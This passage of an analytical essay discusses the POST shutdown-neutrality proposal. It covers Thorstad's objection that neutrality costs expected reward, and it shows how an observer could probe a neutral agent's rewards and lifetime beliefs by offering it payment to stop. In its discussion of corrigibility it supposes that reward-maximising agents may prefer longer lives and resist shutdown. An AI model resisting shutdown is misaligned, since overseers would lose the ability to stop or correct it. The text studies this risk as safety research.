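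Thorstad objects to the aim itself, because there are often good reasons to prefer a longer life. If an agent could collect far more coins by extending its life, a neutral agent would still decline half the time, and the loss has no upper limit. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss. In the two-site example, an agent that chose evenly between two and four decisions would average 4.5 coins, while one that always chose four would get 7, and both would score 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but an agent that maximised them would have to prefer longer lives, and they think such agents are liable to resist shutdown.

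Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training. Thorstad thinks existing arguments have not shown that they would resist when a catastrophe was at stake, since an agent that cares about what people want could take a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would do harm. Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup in case agents turn out not to care about the right things. That purpose seems reasonable, but it makes it important to measure the size of the loss in realistic tasks, and the grids provide little evidence about it.

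### What an observer could learn about such an agent

If someone else fixes the length of its life, a POST agent can plan like any other. For example, it could stay at the near site when it has two decisions left and travel when it has four. An observer could apply the earlier methods to these choices, as long as the agent's mistakes follow a known pattern. But POST allows the agent to want different things in short and long lives. It could collect coins in every four-step life and avoid them in every two-step life. The observer would therefore need a separate reason to assume that the reward is time-homogeneous.

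Offering the agent payment to stop would not reveal the level of its rewards. Suppose it accepts a payment of 5 half the time when it has four decisions left. An observer who assumed the agent was soft-optimal would conclude that continuing is worth exactly 5, and so that the near site gives a reward of about 0.5 a step. If the agent also accepted a payment of 50 half the time, the observer would infer a reward of about 12 a step. This contradiction would help show that the assumption was wrong, because a soft-optimal agent that was indifferent at 5 would almost always accept 50. In practice, the agent's odds of accepting might still shift a little with the size of the offer, since training produces only approximate neutrality.

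The agent's beliefs about its lifetime would be hidden too. An ordinary perfect optimiser that could have either two or four decisions travels to the far site only if it thinks the longer life has a probability above one quarter, so its choice is evidence of what it expects. The Neutrality+ agent travels whatever probability it assigns to the longer life. The observer could tell the two apart by convincing both that this probability had fallen to 10 per cent and seeing which of them still travelled.
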